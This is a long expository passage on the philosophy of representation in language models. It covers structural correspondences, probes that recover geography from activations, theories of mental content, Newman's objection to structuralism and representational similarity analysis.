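# Structural correspondence and the question of what AI systems represent

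## What it means to say that an AI system represents something

A structural correspondence is a mapping between two sets of items that preserves the relations among them. For example, towns that are close together on the ground have dots that are close together on a road map. Researchers have found such correspondences inside neural networks, the programs behind chatbots and image recognition. A network's internal states for colour words or place names can be arranged much like the colours or places themselves, and researchers often conclude that the network represents them. This conclusion may be right, but it goes beyond comparing two arrangements, because it implies that the network's states are about the colours or places. Philosophers of mind and language have argued for decades over what makes a state about something.

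Suppose a language model trained only on text answers correctly when asked whether Lyon lies north of Marseille, as it does for most pairs of large cities. The model may have something like a map inside it, or its training text may have contained so many remarks about where cities lie that it can answer without one. Telling these explanations apart requires a rough idea of how such a model works.

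### How a language model is built and trained

A neural network consists of layers of simple units. Each unit computes a weighted sum of the numbers that reach it from the previous layer, applies a fixed function to the sum and passes the result on. Training changes the weights. A language model is a neural network that processes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It converts each token into a list of numbers and revises the list at every layer. In the transformer, the design behind most current language models, the attention mechanism helps revise each token's list by mixing in numbers from other tokens' lists, with more weight on the tokens that matter in context. In "the Texas town of Paris", attention can add information to the list for "Paris" that the word does not refer to the French capital.

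For a given input, a layer of a network produces a list of numbers called an activation vector. The list may contain several thousand numbers, and one can treat it as a point in a space with one dimension for each number. The "arrangement" of a network's states is where these points lie relative to one another.

Training has two main stages. In pretraining, the network receives the beginning of a passage and outputs a probability for every token that might come next. An algorithm then adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the token that did come next, and repeats this over a corpus that often contains trillions of words. In post-training, engineers train the network further on sample conversations and on responses that people have ranked, so that it favours answers that people judge helpful and honest. Millière and Buckner (2026) warn in *The Philosophy of Language Models* against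 inferring from pretraining that such a network only predicts tokens. Pretraining rewards geographical accuracy only insofar as it helps the network predict what people wrote.

Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) looked for geographical information in the Llama-2 models, which Meta released in 2023. According to *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2024), Gurnee and Tegmark trained a probe, a small model that predicts a property of the input from activation vectors, and the positions it predicted for place names formed a recognisable map of the world. The finding held for both cities and landmarks, and when the prompt was reworded.

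Far simpler systems show something similar. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) reports that geographical maps form curved sheets in both large language models and word embeddings, which assign each word one fixed vector, and traces such geometry to the statistics of language. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) illustrates these statistics. In fixed word vectors, the names of eastern places lie closer to British spellings such as "organising" and "centred", while the names of western places lie closer to words with ties to American universities and cities, such as "purdue" and "anaheim". Many single words track a place's latitude or longitude, with correlations of up to 0.45, though none of them states a coordinate. A probe that recovers longitude from a place name may succeed partly because of the kind of English people use to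 write about the place. Fixed vectors cannot show how much the later layers of a large model add to this.

### Two senses of "representation"

Engineers would readily say that the model represents Lyon. According to *The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026), machine learning researchers usually count any internal encoding of data as a representation, provided the model can do something with it. The activation vector for "Lyon" at any layer qualifies. This usage lets researchers compare, compress and improve encodings without first settling a philosophical dispute, but it also makes the claim that a network has representations nearly empty. *Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025) discusses the philosopher William Ramsey's complaint that almost any causal step between a network's input and its output now counts as a representation, whatever its properties.

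Philosophers usually mean something stronger by "representation", namely a state that has content. The vehicle is the physical or computational state that represents something, and the content is what it represents. The vehicle of a paper map is a pattern of ink, and its content is the layout of some streets. In a language model, the vehicle might be an activation vector or a direction in activation space, and the content might be that Lyon lies at a certain latitude. Machine learning papers often use "feature" for both vehicle and content, so it helps to check which one an author means.

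A state that has content can be wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) gives the example of a belief that today is sunny: a state can be that belief only if it is true on sunny days and false on others. Smoke may be a sign of fire, but smoke without fire is not a mistake. A state misrepresents when its content does not fit the facts on that occasion. For example, Reno, Nevada, lies slightly further west than Los Angeles, because the Californian coast slants eastward as it runs south. If a state inside the model has the content that Reno lies east of Los Angeles, that state is wrong, but a state that merely correlates with various things in the training text cannot be wrong.

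The encyclopedia entry separates the question of why a state has any content at all from the question of why it has one particular content rather than another. A probe that recovers longitude is some help in answering both questions, but it doesn't settle either.

### Information, usability and use

A notion of representation can fall between "any internal encoding" and "a state that can be wrong." *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three concepts of representation that philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists work with, according to whether a state carries information, carries it in a usable form, or has a use in the system.

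On the most permissive concept, a state represents whatever it carries information about. The standard measure is mutual information. Write H(z) for the entropy of a variable z, which is the average surprise in learning its value, and H(z|R) for the entropy that remains once one knows the internal state R. Then

I(R; z) = H(z) − H(z|R).

If half the cities in a test lie east of some meridian and half lie west of it, the entropy of "east or west" is one bit. The information that the activation vector for a city's name carries about the city's side is the entropy that knowing the vector removes. This is one bit if the vector determines the side, and zero if the vector is independent of it.

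This concept is easy to apply, but for many purposes it counts too many things as representations. By its standard, a person's heart rate represents how excited the person is. It also gives a single state many contents. Baker and colleagues mention cells in the visual cortex that respond to a bright patch beside a dark one. Such a cell carries information about an edge in the image, a boundary between two objects and a bit of texture, so by this standard it represents all three. In the same way, a vector that carries information about longitude may also carry information about British spelling. Finally, the concept doesn't allow a representation to be wrong. Baker and colleagues imagine someone in prism glasses that flip the visual image, who reaches left for an object on the right. The information in that person's visual system is as good as anyone's. Likewise, a network whose internal map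 had east and west swapped throughout would carry exactly as much information about longitude as one with a correct map.

Researchers who want to explain how a system could succeed at a task usually require more than that it carries information. The information must also be relevant to the system's goals and in a format that a later stage could use. The texture of a maze's walls is of little use to a rat looking for food, unless the rat can climb out. The retina carries information about which objects are in view, but in such a tangled form that the brain needs many further steps to extract it. The usual test of format is linear decoding, which checks whether a weighted sum of the numbers in the vector yields the property. It seems to do so for place names and coordinates.

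Usability allows for a kind of error. People often see faces in electrical sockets. Considering only the information it carries, the brain state involved might represent "face or socket" and be right every time. If we suppose that its task is to recognise other people, then its response to the socket is a mistake. But the researcher supplies that assumption and also chooses the decoder. Researchers who describe the task differently will attribute different contents, and Baker and colleagues concede that usability offers no way to settle such disagreements. Usable information may also go unused. The model could contain a readable map and still answer the question about Lyon from remembered sentences.

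On the strictest of the three concepts, a state is a representation only if it affects what the system does. Researchers can test this with an intervention, in which they deliberately change an internal state and see how the output changes. Neuroscientists hold that the brain area MT represents motion largely because interfering with it alters a monkey's judgements about which way a field of dots is moving. Evidence that the system uses a state also makes particular errors easier to trace. A wrong answer about Reno might come from a vector that encodes the wrong location for the city, or from an accurate vector that later layers use incorrectly.

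Even a successful intervention may not settle what a state represents. Researchers have known for decades that moving dark spots excite a region of the frog's brain that mediates its strike at prey, but they still disagree about whether this activity means "frog food" or "small moving object". Requiring that a representation be in present use also excludes states that will matter only later, such as a foreign phrase someone memorised by sound before learning the language.

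Baker and colleagues do not rank the three concepts, since each suits some kinds of research. In a small, informal poll at a 2024 conference on computational neuroscience, they asked visitors to their poster which concept they had in mind when they thought about representations and which they used in their publications. Some thought of representations as states that the system uses but published evidence only that the information was usable. Nobody reported the reverse. A reader may therefore take "the model represents longitude" to mean that the model uses information about longitude when the evidence shows only that it could.

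On Yetman's account, a state R of a system represents z if R carries information about z, the system can exploit that information, exploiting it enables robust behaviour towards z, and R plays a causal part in the mechanism behind that behaviour. He offers these conditions as jointly sufficient and leaves open whether they are necessary. For example, someone who can use a map of Toronto only to mop up spilled milk is not exploiting its information about streets. The map also carries information about the ink the printer had in stock, but it does not represent the ink, because nothing its owner does to find the way involves ink. Yetman stays neutral on whether language models represent the world or only features of text.

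### Four families of theories of content

Causal and informational theories start from the idea that a state is about what causes it or what it reliably goes with. Dennis Stampe, who helped launch them in 1977, pointed out that a photograph is of Judy and not her identical twin Trudy because Judy stood in front of the camera. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* explains, the main difficulty is Jerry Fodor's disjunction problem. A fox in poor light can cause the state that dogs normally cause, and the theory must then explain why the state means "dog" and is mistaken rather than "dog or fox" and correct. It is equally unclear which link in the causal chain the state is about, the dog or its image on the retina. For the model, the chain runs from Lyon through the people who wrote about Lyon to strings of characters, and the model's state could be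 about any of these.

On structural theories, a set of states represents a domain because the relations among the states mirror the relations in the domain. Maps are the natural example, and the geographical findings fit these theories best. Their weakness is that several quite different domains can share one structure, so structure alone may not settle which of them the states are about, as Goldstein and Levinstein acknowledge. Millière and Buckner add that correspondences are everywhere and trivial to find. Defenders usually reply that the system must exploit the correspondence, meaning that its use of the correspondence must explain its success at a task.

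Teleosemantic theories tie a state's content to its function, or what it is supposed to do. A state can fail to perform its function and still have it, just as a heart that fails to pump still has the function of pumping. If a frog's brain state exists because it is useful for catching flies, then it is in error when a passing bee triggers it. Many defenders, including Nicholas Shea in his theory of task functions, allow functions to come from learning as well as evolution. For a language model, the obvious source is training. But pretraining selects states for predicting text, and a state with that function may be about words rather than cities. Millière and Buckner report one reply, that training on human preferences also selects states for their contribution to factually accurate answers.

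Inferential-role theories hold that a concept's meaning lies in its connections to other concepts. Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill have used this idea to argue that language models can acquire meanings from text. They note that words such as "justice" have no clear object to point at, and that text contains plenty of evidence about how concepts are related. Millière and Buckner list the standard objections. If meaning depends on the whole network of connections, any change to the network could alter every meaning in it, and it is hard to see how connections among symbols alone could make a sentence true or false. It is also unclear whether statistical association amounts to inference. A model might connect "Lyon", "north" and "Marseille" in all the right ways without the words referring to anything in the world.

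Philosophers often combine these ideas, for instance by holding that a structural correspondence is a representation when the system has the function of exploiting it. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that language models satisfy each of several conditions taken from the causal, structural, teleosemantic and other traditions. Even if the models do, they may not fully satisfy any one theory, since a system can meet one requirement from each theory without meeting the rest.

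### Internal states and printed words

Goldstein and Levinstein say explicitly that they are asking about a model's activations, not the text it produces. The two are easy to confuse because the text is what everyone sees. Philosophers have traditionally explained the meaning of words in terms of the content of thoughts. The sign "%" means percent because people have agreed to use it that way, but a thought about percentages needs no such agreement. *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024) accordingly distinguishes theories of how mental states get their content from theories of how linguistic expressions get their meaning, and notes that early philosophical work on language models relied mostly on theories of mental content.

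For a language model, the usual order of explanation may not hold. Suppose a model prints "Los Angeles lies east of Reno". This is true, and some philosophers would say that "Reno" here names Reno because the people who wrote the training text used the name for that city. Their argument does not require any activation vector to represent anything. A vector might also encode Reno's location correctly while the model prints a falsehood because it follows a common phrase. Baker and colleagues allow that a model might have representations of language in all three of their senses without genuinely understanding the language it processes.

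### What has to be tested

The claim "The model represents where cities lie" combines at least seven questions. Some require measurement and others require argument, and a good result on one does not guarantee a good result on another.

1. Which correspondence does the claim assert? Someone has to specify which internal states go with which cities, and which relation among the states, such as the distance between two vectors, goes with which relation on the ground.
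2. How close is the match? An internal arrangement might keep the continents apart and still scramble the towns within each country.
3. Is it closer than chance would make it? Vectors with thousands of numbers offer many opportunities for accidental resemblance, so the score needs a null baseline, the score that two unrelated sets of activations would get by chance.
4. Can a probe decode the coordinates, including those of cities that were absent from the probe's own training data?
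5. Does the model use the structure? If an intervention moves the vector for Lyon southward, the model should begin to place Lyon south of Marseille.
6. What is the structure about? It might concern cities, or it might concern the ways in which people write about cities, and these would make different states count as errors.
7. What follows for the meaning of words? The name "Lyon" in the model's output might refer to the city because of the internal map, or it might do so without one.

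## Stating the correspondence, and why some correspondence always exists

If a researcher claims that a model's states are arranged like cities, but means only that some unspecified relation among the states matches the geography, the claim is true of almost anything. The mathematician Max Newman showed this in *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"* (1928), and philosophers still use versions of his result to argue against structural accounts of representation.

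### Structures and mappings

A relational structure is a set of items and one or more relations among them. The cities Marseille, Lyon, Paris and Lille form one structure under the relation "lies north of" and a different one under "has more inhabitants than".

Write V for a relation among the vehicles and H for a relation among the items outside, and let f be a function that assigns an item to each vehicle. The function is a structural correspondence if, for any two vehicles v and w,

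V(v, w) if and only if H(f(v), f(w)).

In other words, two vehicles stand in the inner relation exactly when their items stand in the outer one. Suppose f maps each activation vector to the city whose name produced it, and V holds between two vectors when the first has the larger value along a given direction in activation space. If H is "lies north of", then one vector must have a larger value than another exactly when its city lies further north.

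Mathematicians call a function that preserves relations a homomorphism, and it may assign the same item to several vehicles. "Lyon" and the old English spelling "Lyons" could produce two vectors that are both assigned the same city. Because no city lies north of itself, the two vectors would need the same value along the direction. Many textbooks use a weaker condition, that H holds wherever V does, but this is too easy to satisfy. If H is "lies within five kilometres of", one could meet the textbook condition by assigning Lyon to every vector, since Lyon lies within five kilometres of itself.

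An isomorphism is stricter because it pairs each vehicle with a different item and leaves no item out, so the function also works in reverse. Isaac (2019), in *The Allegory of Isomorphism*, points out that even this term has no definite meaning until someone specifies which relations it preserves. The counting numbers and the fractions are isomorphic as bare sets, since one can pair them off with none left over, but not as ordered sets. There is always another fraction between two different fractions, but there is no counting number between 2 and 3.

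Brains and neural networks are unlikely to match anything this exactly. O'Brien and Opie (2004), in *Notes towards a structuralist theory of mental representation*, require only that the physical relations in one system preserve some of the relational organisation of the other. A correspondence is partial if it covers only some of the items or relations. The London Underground map, for example, preserves the connections between stations but not most of the distances. A correspondence is approximate if it fails for some pairs. If a model of four cities wrongly places Lyon south of Marseille but gets everything else right, it preserves five of the six pairs.

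That count depends on keeping the assignment of vectors to cities fixed. If we can reassign vectors to improve the match, we can assign the vector for "Lyon" to Marseille and the vector for "Marseille" to Lyon. The match is then perfect, and the model no longer counts as mistaken. A structuralist who wants to allow for errors therefore needs a reason other than the quality of the match for assigning a vector to one city rather than another.

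### Relations of different kinds

The definitions do not require V and H to be similar relations. Newman illustrated this with a group of people, some of whom know one another. If we draw a dot for each person and a line between the dots of any two who know each other, the drawing has the same structure as the group, although being joined by a line is nothing like knowing someone. Likewise, in an old-fashioned thermostat, a strip of two metals bends further as the room warms, so degrees of curvature correspond to temperatures.

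In a well-known case from psychology, Roger Shepard and Jacqueline Metzler asked people whether two pictures showed the same three-dimensional object in different orientations. As Isaac recounts, their response time rose linearly with the angle between the orientations. A temporal relation inside the subject thus corresponded to a spatial one. Shepard could establish this without knowing what the mental states were made of. He called this a "second-order" isomorphism because the resemblance holds between two patterns of change and does not require a mental state with the same shape as the object.

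Place cells in the rat's hippocampus are the example philosophers use most. Each cell is most active when the rat is in a particular spot. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, explains that cells for adjacent spots have strong excitatory connections and so tend to be active together. Connections between cells thus correspond to closeness between places. Similarly, distances between a language model's activation vectors could correspond to kilometres, differences in hue or the years between two events, without any layer needing to contain a picture of France.

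Swoyer (1991), in *Structural representation and surrogative reasoning*, explains that a representation is useful when it shares an abstract structure with the thing it depicts, because one can then draw conclusions about the thing by reasoning about the representation. For example, a navigator can measure the distance between two harbours with a ruler and a chart, without sailing between them.

Theorists disagree about whether a relation between representations must itself represent something. According to *Predication as Structural Representation; Concepts as Information Compression-Decompression Hubs*, the psychologist C. R. Gallistel requires only that each relation among the represented items has a counterpart among their representations. Nicholas Shea's narrower definition also requires the counterpart to represent something. For example, if the vector for "Lille" has a larger value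 than the vector for "Paris", Shea's definition is met only if that difference represents that Lille lies further north.

### Four cities and four colours

Four vectors can be matched one-to-one with four cities in 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 ways, because the first vector can go with any of the four cities, the second with any of the remaining three, and so on. Suppose the vectors are ordered by their value along a direction and the cities from south to north. Only one of the 24 assignments preserves the order. It matches the vector with the smallest value to Marseille, the next to Lyon, the next to Paris and the largest to Lille. Anyone who knew both orders could work out which vector belongs to which city from the structure alone.

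Structure does not always determine which vector stands for which colour. Red, yellow, green and blue lie in that order round the colour circle. Suppose that a network's vectors for the four colour words sit at the corners of a square in the same order, and let the relations V and H both be "is next to". The vector for "red" can be matched with any of the four colours. One of its neighbours can then be matched with either neighbour of that colour, which fixes the other two matches. So 4 × 2 = 8 assignments preserve adjacency, including one that swaps red with green and leaves yellow and blue alone. All eight are isomorphisms, so the structure cannot determine whether the vector for "red" stands for red, yellow, green or blue.

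If two structures are isomorphic, the number of isomorphisms between them equals the number of symmetries either one has. A symmetry, or automorphism, is an isomorphism from a structure to itself. A square has eight symmetries: four rotations, including the one that leaves everything in place, and four reflections.

| Relation that the assignment must preserve | Assignments that preserve it, out of 24 |
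|---|---|
| "Lies north of", for four cities at different latitudes | 1 |
| "Is next to", for four items in a row | 2 |
| "Is next to", for four items round a square | 8 |
| No relation | 24 |

Adding relations removes symmetries. Yellow is the lightest of the four colours. If an assignment must also match the lightest colour with one particular vector, only two of the eight assignments remain: the intended one and the one that swaps red with green. A full ranking by lightness, without ties, would leave just one.

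Researchers rarely search through assignments, because they know which word they typed. They match the colour red with the vector that the word "red" produced. This is sensible, but it relies on what caused the vector and on what the word means in English. Neither is a fact about the network's internal structure, so a theory meant to derive content from structure alone cannot use them.

### Newman's argument

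Newman was replying to Bertrand Russell, who had argued in *The Analysis of Matter* (1927) that we can know only the structure of the unperceived world. Russell reasoned that if someone hears notes of different pitches, different stimuli must have reached the ear. The stimuli therefore form a series that corresponds to the series of pitches, although we cannot know what they are like in themselves. Newman compared such knowledge to what one could tell a blind man about a picture. He found the view attractive, but argued that it leaves us knowing almost nothing about the unperceived world.

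1. Two systems have the same structure if one can pair their members so that the relation holds between two members of one system exactly when the other relation holds between their partners. The nature of the relations is irrelevant.
2. If we know only the structure of the world, all we can claim is that there is some relation under which the world has a certain structure W. We cannot add what the relation is, because that would be knowledge of more than structure.
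3. On Russell's own definition, a relation between two things is simply a class of pairs, and any class of pairs will do, however arbitrary.
4. Take any collection with as many members as W. Pair its members with those of W in any way you like, and collect the pairs whose partners are related in W. The result is a relation, and under it the collection has the structure W.
5. So any collection of the right size has the structure W under some relation. Russell's claim tells us how many things there are in the world and nothing more.

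In symbols, let ⟨A, R⟩ be any structure, B any set of the same size and f any one-to-one pairing of A with B. Define

S = {(f(a), f(b)) : R(a, b)}.

Then f is an isomorphism from ⟨A, R⟩ to ⟨B, S⟩, because we chose the members of S to make it one.

B can be four objects on a desk. We can pair Marseille with a mug, Lyon with a key, Paris with a stamp and Lille with a pencil. "Lies north of" holds for six ordered pairs of cities, such as Lille and Paris, and each corresponds to an ordered pair of objects, such as the pencil and the stamp. If we define "norther than" as the relation that holds for just these six pairs of objects, then the objects have exactly the same structure under "norther than" as the cities have under "lies north of".

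Even a small collection offers many relations to choose from. Four objects form 16 ordered pairs, counting each object paired with itself, and a relation can include or omit each pair, so there are 2¹⁶ = 65,536 binary relations on four objects. Of these, 24 put the objects in order from first to last, and three arrange them round a square. Ten objects have 2¹⁰⁰ binary relations, which is more than 10³⁰. If a collection has more members than the structure needs, one can ignore the extras.

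### What follows from the argument and what does not

An untrained language model with random weights might produce a different vector for each of fifty city names. We can define a relation that holds between two vectors when the first vector's city is farther north than the second's. Under this relation, the vectors are isomorphic to the cities ordered by latitude. The same construction works for any network that gives the cities different vectors, so the existence of such a relation is no evidence that the network has learned or represents anything. Isomorphism therefore cannot be sufficient for representation if the relation on the network's states may be any set of pairs.

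It does not follow that every claim of structural correspondence is trivial. Shea (2013), in *Millikan's Isomorphism Requirement*, explains why with his son's music class, where children and their parents sit in a circle. The parent of the child on one's own child's left is also the parent on one's own left. Now suppose that the parents change seats at random. Some function on the parents will still match "the child to the left": go from a parent to that parent's child, move one child to the left, and go to that child's parent. Shea writes this as

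g(y) = I(f(I⁻¹(y))),

where I takes each child to its parent and f takes each child to the child on its left. A suitable g always exists, but after the reshuffle it will usually not be "the parent to the left". With four families, only one in six random seatings of the parents would make it so.

A match between two relations specified beforehand is therefore a demanding condition. Suppose a researcher decides in advance to order the vectors along a particular direction, order the cities by latitude, and assign each vector to the city whose name produced it. A random order of the vectors has one chance in 24 of matching for four cities, and about one in 3 × 10⁶⁴ for fifty.

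Many studies fall between the two extremes. A researcher who tries every layer and several measures of distance, then reports the best match, regains some of the freedom that makes Newman's construction work. Claims about which algorithm a network runs face the same problem. A theorem about alignment maps, the functions that translate activations into an algorithm's variables, shows how serious the problem becomes if the maps can take any form.

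### Restricting the relations

Newman anticipated the objection that "norther than", as defined for the desk, is a mere list of pairs and not a genuine relation. He called a relation "fictitious" if its only property is that it holds between the things it holds between, and "real" otherwise, but argued that the distinction does not help. For example, a fictitious relation might connect one of four events with each of the other three. If we already know one structure that the events have, we can use it to name them, say, *a*, *α*, *β* and *γ*. "Denoted by letters of different alphabets" is then a real relation that connects exactly the same events as the fictitious one.

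A defender of Russell would have to dismiss this relation as unimportant, but Newman saw no way to rank relations by importance when all we know about them is which things they connect. The untrained model raises the same difficulty. "Produced by the name of a more northerly city" is a real relation among the model's vectors, not a mere list, but it has nothing to do with how the model works.

Other philosophers have nevertheless tried to restrict the relations. Isaac reports that Rudolf Carnap, who faced a similar worry in 1928, relied on "founded" relations, which are natural and open to experience. David Lewis, answering a later argument by Hilary Putnam, held that some relations are more natural than others and that our theories can be about only these. Russell wrote to Newman in April 1928 and, on Isaac's reading, acknowledged the force of the criticism and proposed a relation, "co-punctuality",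 that we can perceive among our own percepts. Landini (2018), in *Well-Ordering in the Russell–Newman Controversy*, argues that the published letter is missing a crucial "not", so it is less certain how Russell saw the challenge. Isaac takes all three replies to concede that our knowledge cannot be of structure alone.

A structuralist about neural networks can make that concession more easily than Russell could. Newman's objection depended on our not knowing the relations among unperceived events, whereas engineers can compute the distances and angles between activation vectors. But naturalness is still a poor test of which relations matter. The memory cells that store a vector have natural spatial relations, and moving the data to another chip can change those relations without changing the model's answers.

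An unnatural relation can also be useful. Honeybees direct one another to nectar by dancing, and Shea imagines a simplified code in which the distance is 300 metres divided by the number of waggles. One waggle means 300 metres, two mean 150, three mean 100, four mean 75 and five mean 60. He then scrambles the list so that one waggle goes with 75 metres, two with 300, three with 60, four with 150 and five with 100. If dancers and followers both kept to the scrambled list, the bees would still find nectar. Ruth Millikan's theory, which ties a signal's content to how its users respond, would then assign the scrambled distances as contents. But the scrambled list covers only the dances on it, whereas the formula also assigns 50 metres to a dance of six waggles, even if no bee has ever performed one.

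### Requiring exploitation

Many structuralists now look for the restriction in the system itself. Artiga (2026) lists ten defences of versions of the view that exploiting a correspondence is a key part of what makes a mechanism a clear case of representation. Shea argues in *Exploited isomorphism and structural representation* (2014) that an isomorphism can contribute to content only if the system can use it and does.

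This requirement deals with Newman's construction by restricting both relations. Later processing has to respond to the inner relation, and the outer relation has to matter to the system's task. A rat's brain responds to the connections between place cells, and closeness matters to a rat looking for a short route to food. In the untrained model, by contrast, the numbers in the vectors need not reflect which city lies further north, so later layers have nothing to respond to.

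But if use picks out the right correspondence, the correspondence itself may not help explain what a representation means. Shea raised this problem for Millikan, who had treated isomorphism as the basic representing relation and used biological function to account for errors. Shea argued that function alone explains content. After seeing a dance at a certain angle to the vertical, bees found nectar by flying at the same angle to the sun, and this history explains what the dance means. Once a theory has assigned a different content to each dance, an isomorphism follows automatically, because any one-to-one assignment preserves some relation or other.

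Structuralists can answer this only if the system uses the relations among the vehicles. Suppose a language model's later layers treated each city's vector as a lookup-table entry with its own response. The model might answer every question correctly, but the arrangement of the vectors would contribute nothing. The arrangement would matter if the layers compared vectors, so that the model could place an unfamiliar town correctly because of where its vector fell among the others. Even then, as Williams notes, the match with geography might be a by-product of a match with something else that explains the model's behaviour more directly.

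### Isaac's two levels

Isaac tries to answer Newman without relying on natural relations. He compares claims of isomorphism to allegories because both can be read on two levels. At the theoretical level, the claim is that the vehicle and the target each consist of related elements, that the relations of one mirror those of the other, and that something explains the match, such as a mechanism that produces it. At the formal level, one compares mathematical models of the vehicle and the target, and may be able to prove that the models are isomorphic. A landscape, for example, is not a mathematical object and can be modeled in many ways, so a proof about one model does not automatically hold for the landscape.

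Isaac thinks Newman and Putnam confuse these levels. His main example is Putnam's argument that any physical system carries out any computation of a simple kind. Putnam divides the system's behaviour into successive states and labels them to match the states of the computation. Isaac compares this to inventing a new order for the fractions that matches the order of the counting numbers. This can be done, but it would convince nobody that the two are isomorphic as ordered sets, because the question was about the order the fractions already had.

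David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel's research on cat vision is his example of how to look for a correspondence properly. They knew that the wiring of the visual system carries the structure of a scene from the eye to the cortex, and they could record single cells firing, but they did not know which elements of the scene the cells corresponded to. Spots of light and dark had no effect. Then someone pushed a slide too far into the projector, a line moved across the cat's view, and a cell fired. They had found that the cells respond to edges moving at particular orientations. Only features that affected the cells through the eye were candidates, so Hubel and Wiesel could not simply stipulate a structure.

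For Isaac, the admissible relations are those that researchers accept as candidates before they establish the match. This is good advice for studying neural networks, since it rules out inventing a relation to fit the result. It is less convincing as an account of what makes a state represent something. If a network's states represent cities, they presumably did so before anyone examined them, so researchers' choices cannot be what makes them represent cities. Isaac does allow that physiology, environment and evolution constrain mental representations, and architecture and training could similarly constrain a network's representations. But architecture and training affect which relations the network's processing responds to, so including them brings his view close to the requirement of exploitation.

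### Symmetric resemblance and one-way representation

A map represents a town, but the town does not normally represent the map. Isomorphism has no such direction, because the inverse of an isomorphism is also an isomorphism. Nelson Goodman objected on these grounds to the idea that pictures represent by resembling things. A portrait resembles its sitter as much as the sitter resembles the portrait, but only the portrait represents. Everything also resembles itself perfectly, and hardly anything represents itself. Mauricio Suárez has made the same objection to accounts of scientific representation that rely on isomorphism.

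Replacing isomorphism with homomorphism helps only a little. A homomorphism can assign several vehicles to one item, and such a function has no inverse, so the correspondence can hold in only one direction. But every structure still has a homomorphism to itself, and the correspondence is symmetric again whenever the assignment is one-to-one and leaves nothing out.

Structuralists usually reply that representation requires more than correspondence, and that use determines which thing represents which. Ghins, in *The structural view of representation*, treats representing as an act in which a user, in a given context, transfers structure from a target to the thing that will represent it. He considers an isomorphism or homomorphism necessary for the representation to succeed, but not sufficient. On this view, a map represents the town because travellers use it to find their way there. If a printer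 walked round the town to check a batch of maps, one might even say that the town represented the map.

Contessa, in *Representation, Interpretation, and Surrogative Reasoning*, gives the user a larger role. He holds that a vehicle represents a target for someone who interprets it in terms of the target and could use that interpretation to draw inferences about the target. The inferences must follow from the interpretation, but their conclusions may be false, so a badly surveyed map can still represent the town. A theory that required an exact match would rule out such misrepresentation.

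Chakravartty (2009), in *Informational versus functional theories of scientific representation*, calls theories that emphasise similarity or isomorphism "informational" and theories that emphasise what people do with representations "functional". The structuralist reply combines the two, saying that the match in structure explains why a representation is accurate, and how the representation is used explains why it represents one thing and not another.

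Maps and scientific models have human users, but nobody reads the activation vectors while a language model answers a question. A structuralist about brains or networks therefore has to find the direction of representation in how the system itself uses its states. A rat uses the connections between its place cells to get through a maze, not the reverse. The equivalent in a language model would be later layers using the arrangement of city vectors to answer questions about cities, and only experiments can show whether they do.

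## Measuring how closely two structures match

Once a researcher has specified which internal relation should correspond to which external one, they can measure how closely the two match. For a relation that either holds or doesn't, such as "lies north of", they can count the pairs of items on which the two relations agree. But many relations come in degrees. Crimson looks a lot like scarlet, somewhat like orange and hardly at all like green. In these cases, researchers compare the similarities among items in one system with the similarities among the corresponding items in the other.

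### Similarities among items

Shepard and Susan Chipman set out this idea in 1970 in a study of how people remember the shapes of 15 American states. Participants ranked all 105 pairs of states by similarity, once from the names alone and once while looking at the outlines, and the two rankings agreed closely. Shepard and Chipman viewed the match between mental representations and shapes as a second-order isomorphism, so the representation of a square should be more like that of a rectangle than like that of a green flash.

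The researcher chooses some items, computes the distance between every two of them in each system, and compares the two tables of distances. Each step involves a decision that can change the result. If the items are three reds and three blues, almost any system that separates red from blue will score well. The distance between two activation vectors might be the straight-line (Euclidean) distance or the cosine distance, which depends only on the angle between the vectors.

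The best-known version is representational similarity analysis (RSA), which Nikolaus Kriegeskorte and other neuroscientists introduced in 2008. It usually compares the tables by rank. Suppose that items A, B, C and D lie at positions 0, 1, 3 and 7 in one system and at 0, 2, 3 and 7 in another. Four items form six pairs:

| Pair | Distance in first system | Distance in second system | Rank in first | Rank in second |
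|---|---|---|---|---|
| A–B | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| B–C | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| A–C | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| C–D | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| B–D | 6 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| A–D | 7 | 7 | 6 | 6 |

Spearman's rank correlation, for m pairs whose ranks differ by d, is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (m(m² − 1)).

Only the first two pairs differ in rank, each by 1, so Σd² = 2 and ρ = 1 − 12/210 = 0.943. A score of 1 means both systems put the pairs in the same order, and −1 means the orders are opposite. The distance between B and D also differs between the systems, but this does not affect the score because the pair ranks fifth in both.

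Some studies use Kendall's τ, which is the share of comparisons between pairs that come out the same way in both systems minus the share that come out the opposite way. Six pairs allow 15 comparisons. Here 14 agree and one disagrees, so τ = 13/15 ≈ 0.867. This is lower than ρ for the same data, so a τ from one study cannot be compared directly with a ρ from another.

The distances in a table are also not independent. In the example, moving only B changed three of the six distances. Researchers therefore often judge a score by shuffling which item goes with which and recomputing the score.

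### Churchland's state spaces

Laakso and Cottrell used essentially this procedure, before it was called RSA, to answer a philosophical objection. In the 1980s, the philosopher Paul Churchland had proposed that a concept is a point or region in a space whose dimensions are the activities of neurons. On his view, concepts are similar in meaning if they lie close together in this space.

Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore objected in their book *Holism* (1992) that closeness makes sense only within a single space. To compare Anna's concept of red with Ben's, one would have to put both in the same space, but Anna and Ben do not share neurons or even have the same number of them. Churchland could reply that a dimension in Anna's space is the same as one in Ben's if both stand for the same property, such as brightness, but he would then be using sameness of content to explain similarity of content.

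Fodor and Lepore also pressed him on the difference between concepts and beliefs. Anna's neural response to dogs may reflect being bitten by one as a child. If Ben's response differs for this reason, he and Anna might still have the same concept of a dog but different beliefs about dogs. The positions of points in a space do not show whether two people differ in their concepts or only in their beliefs.

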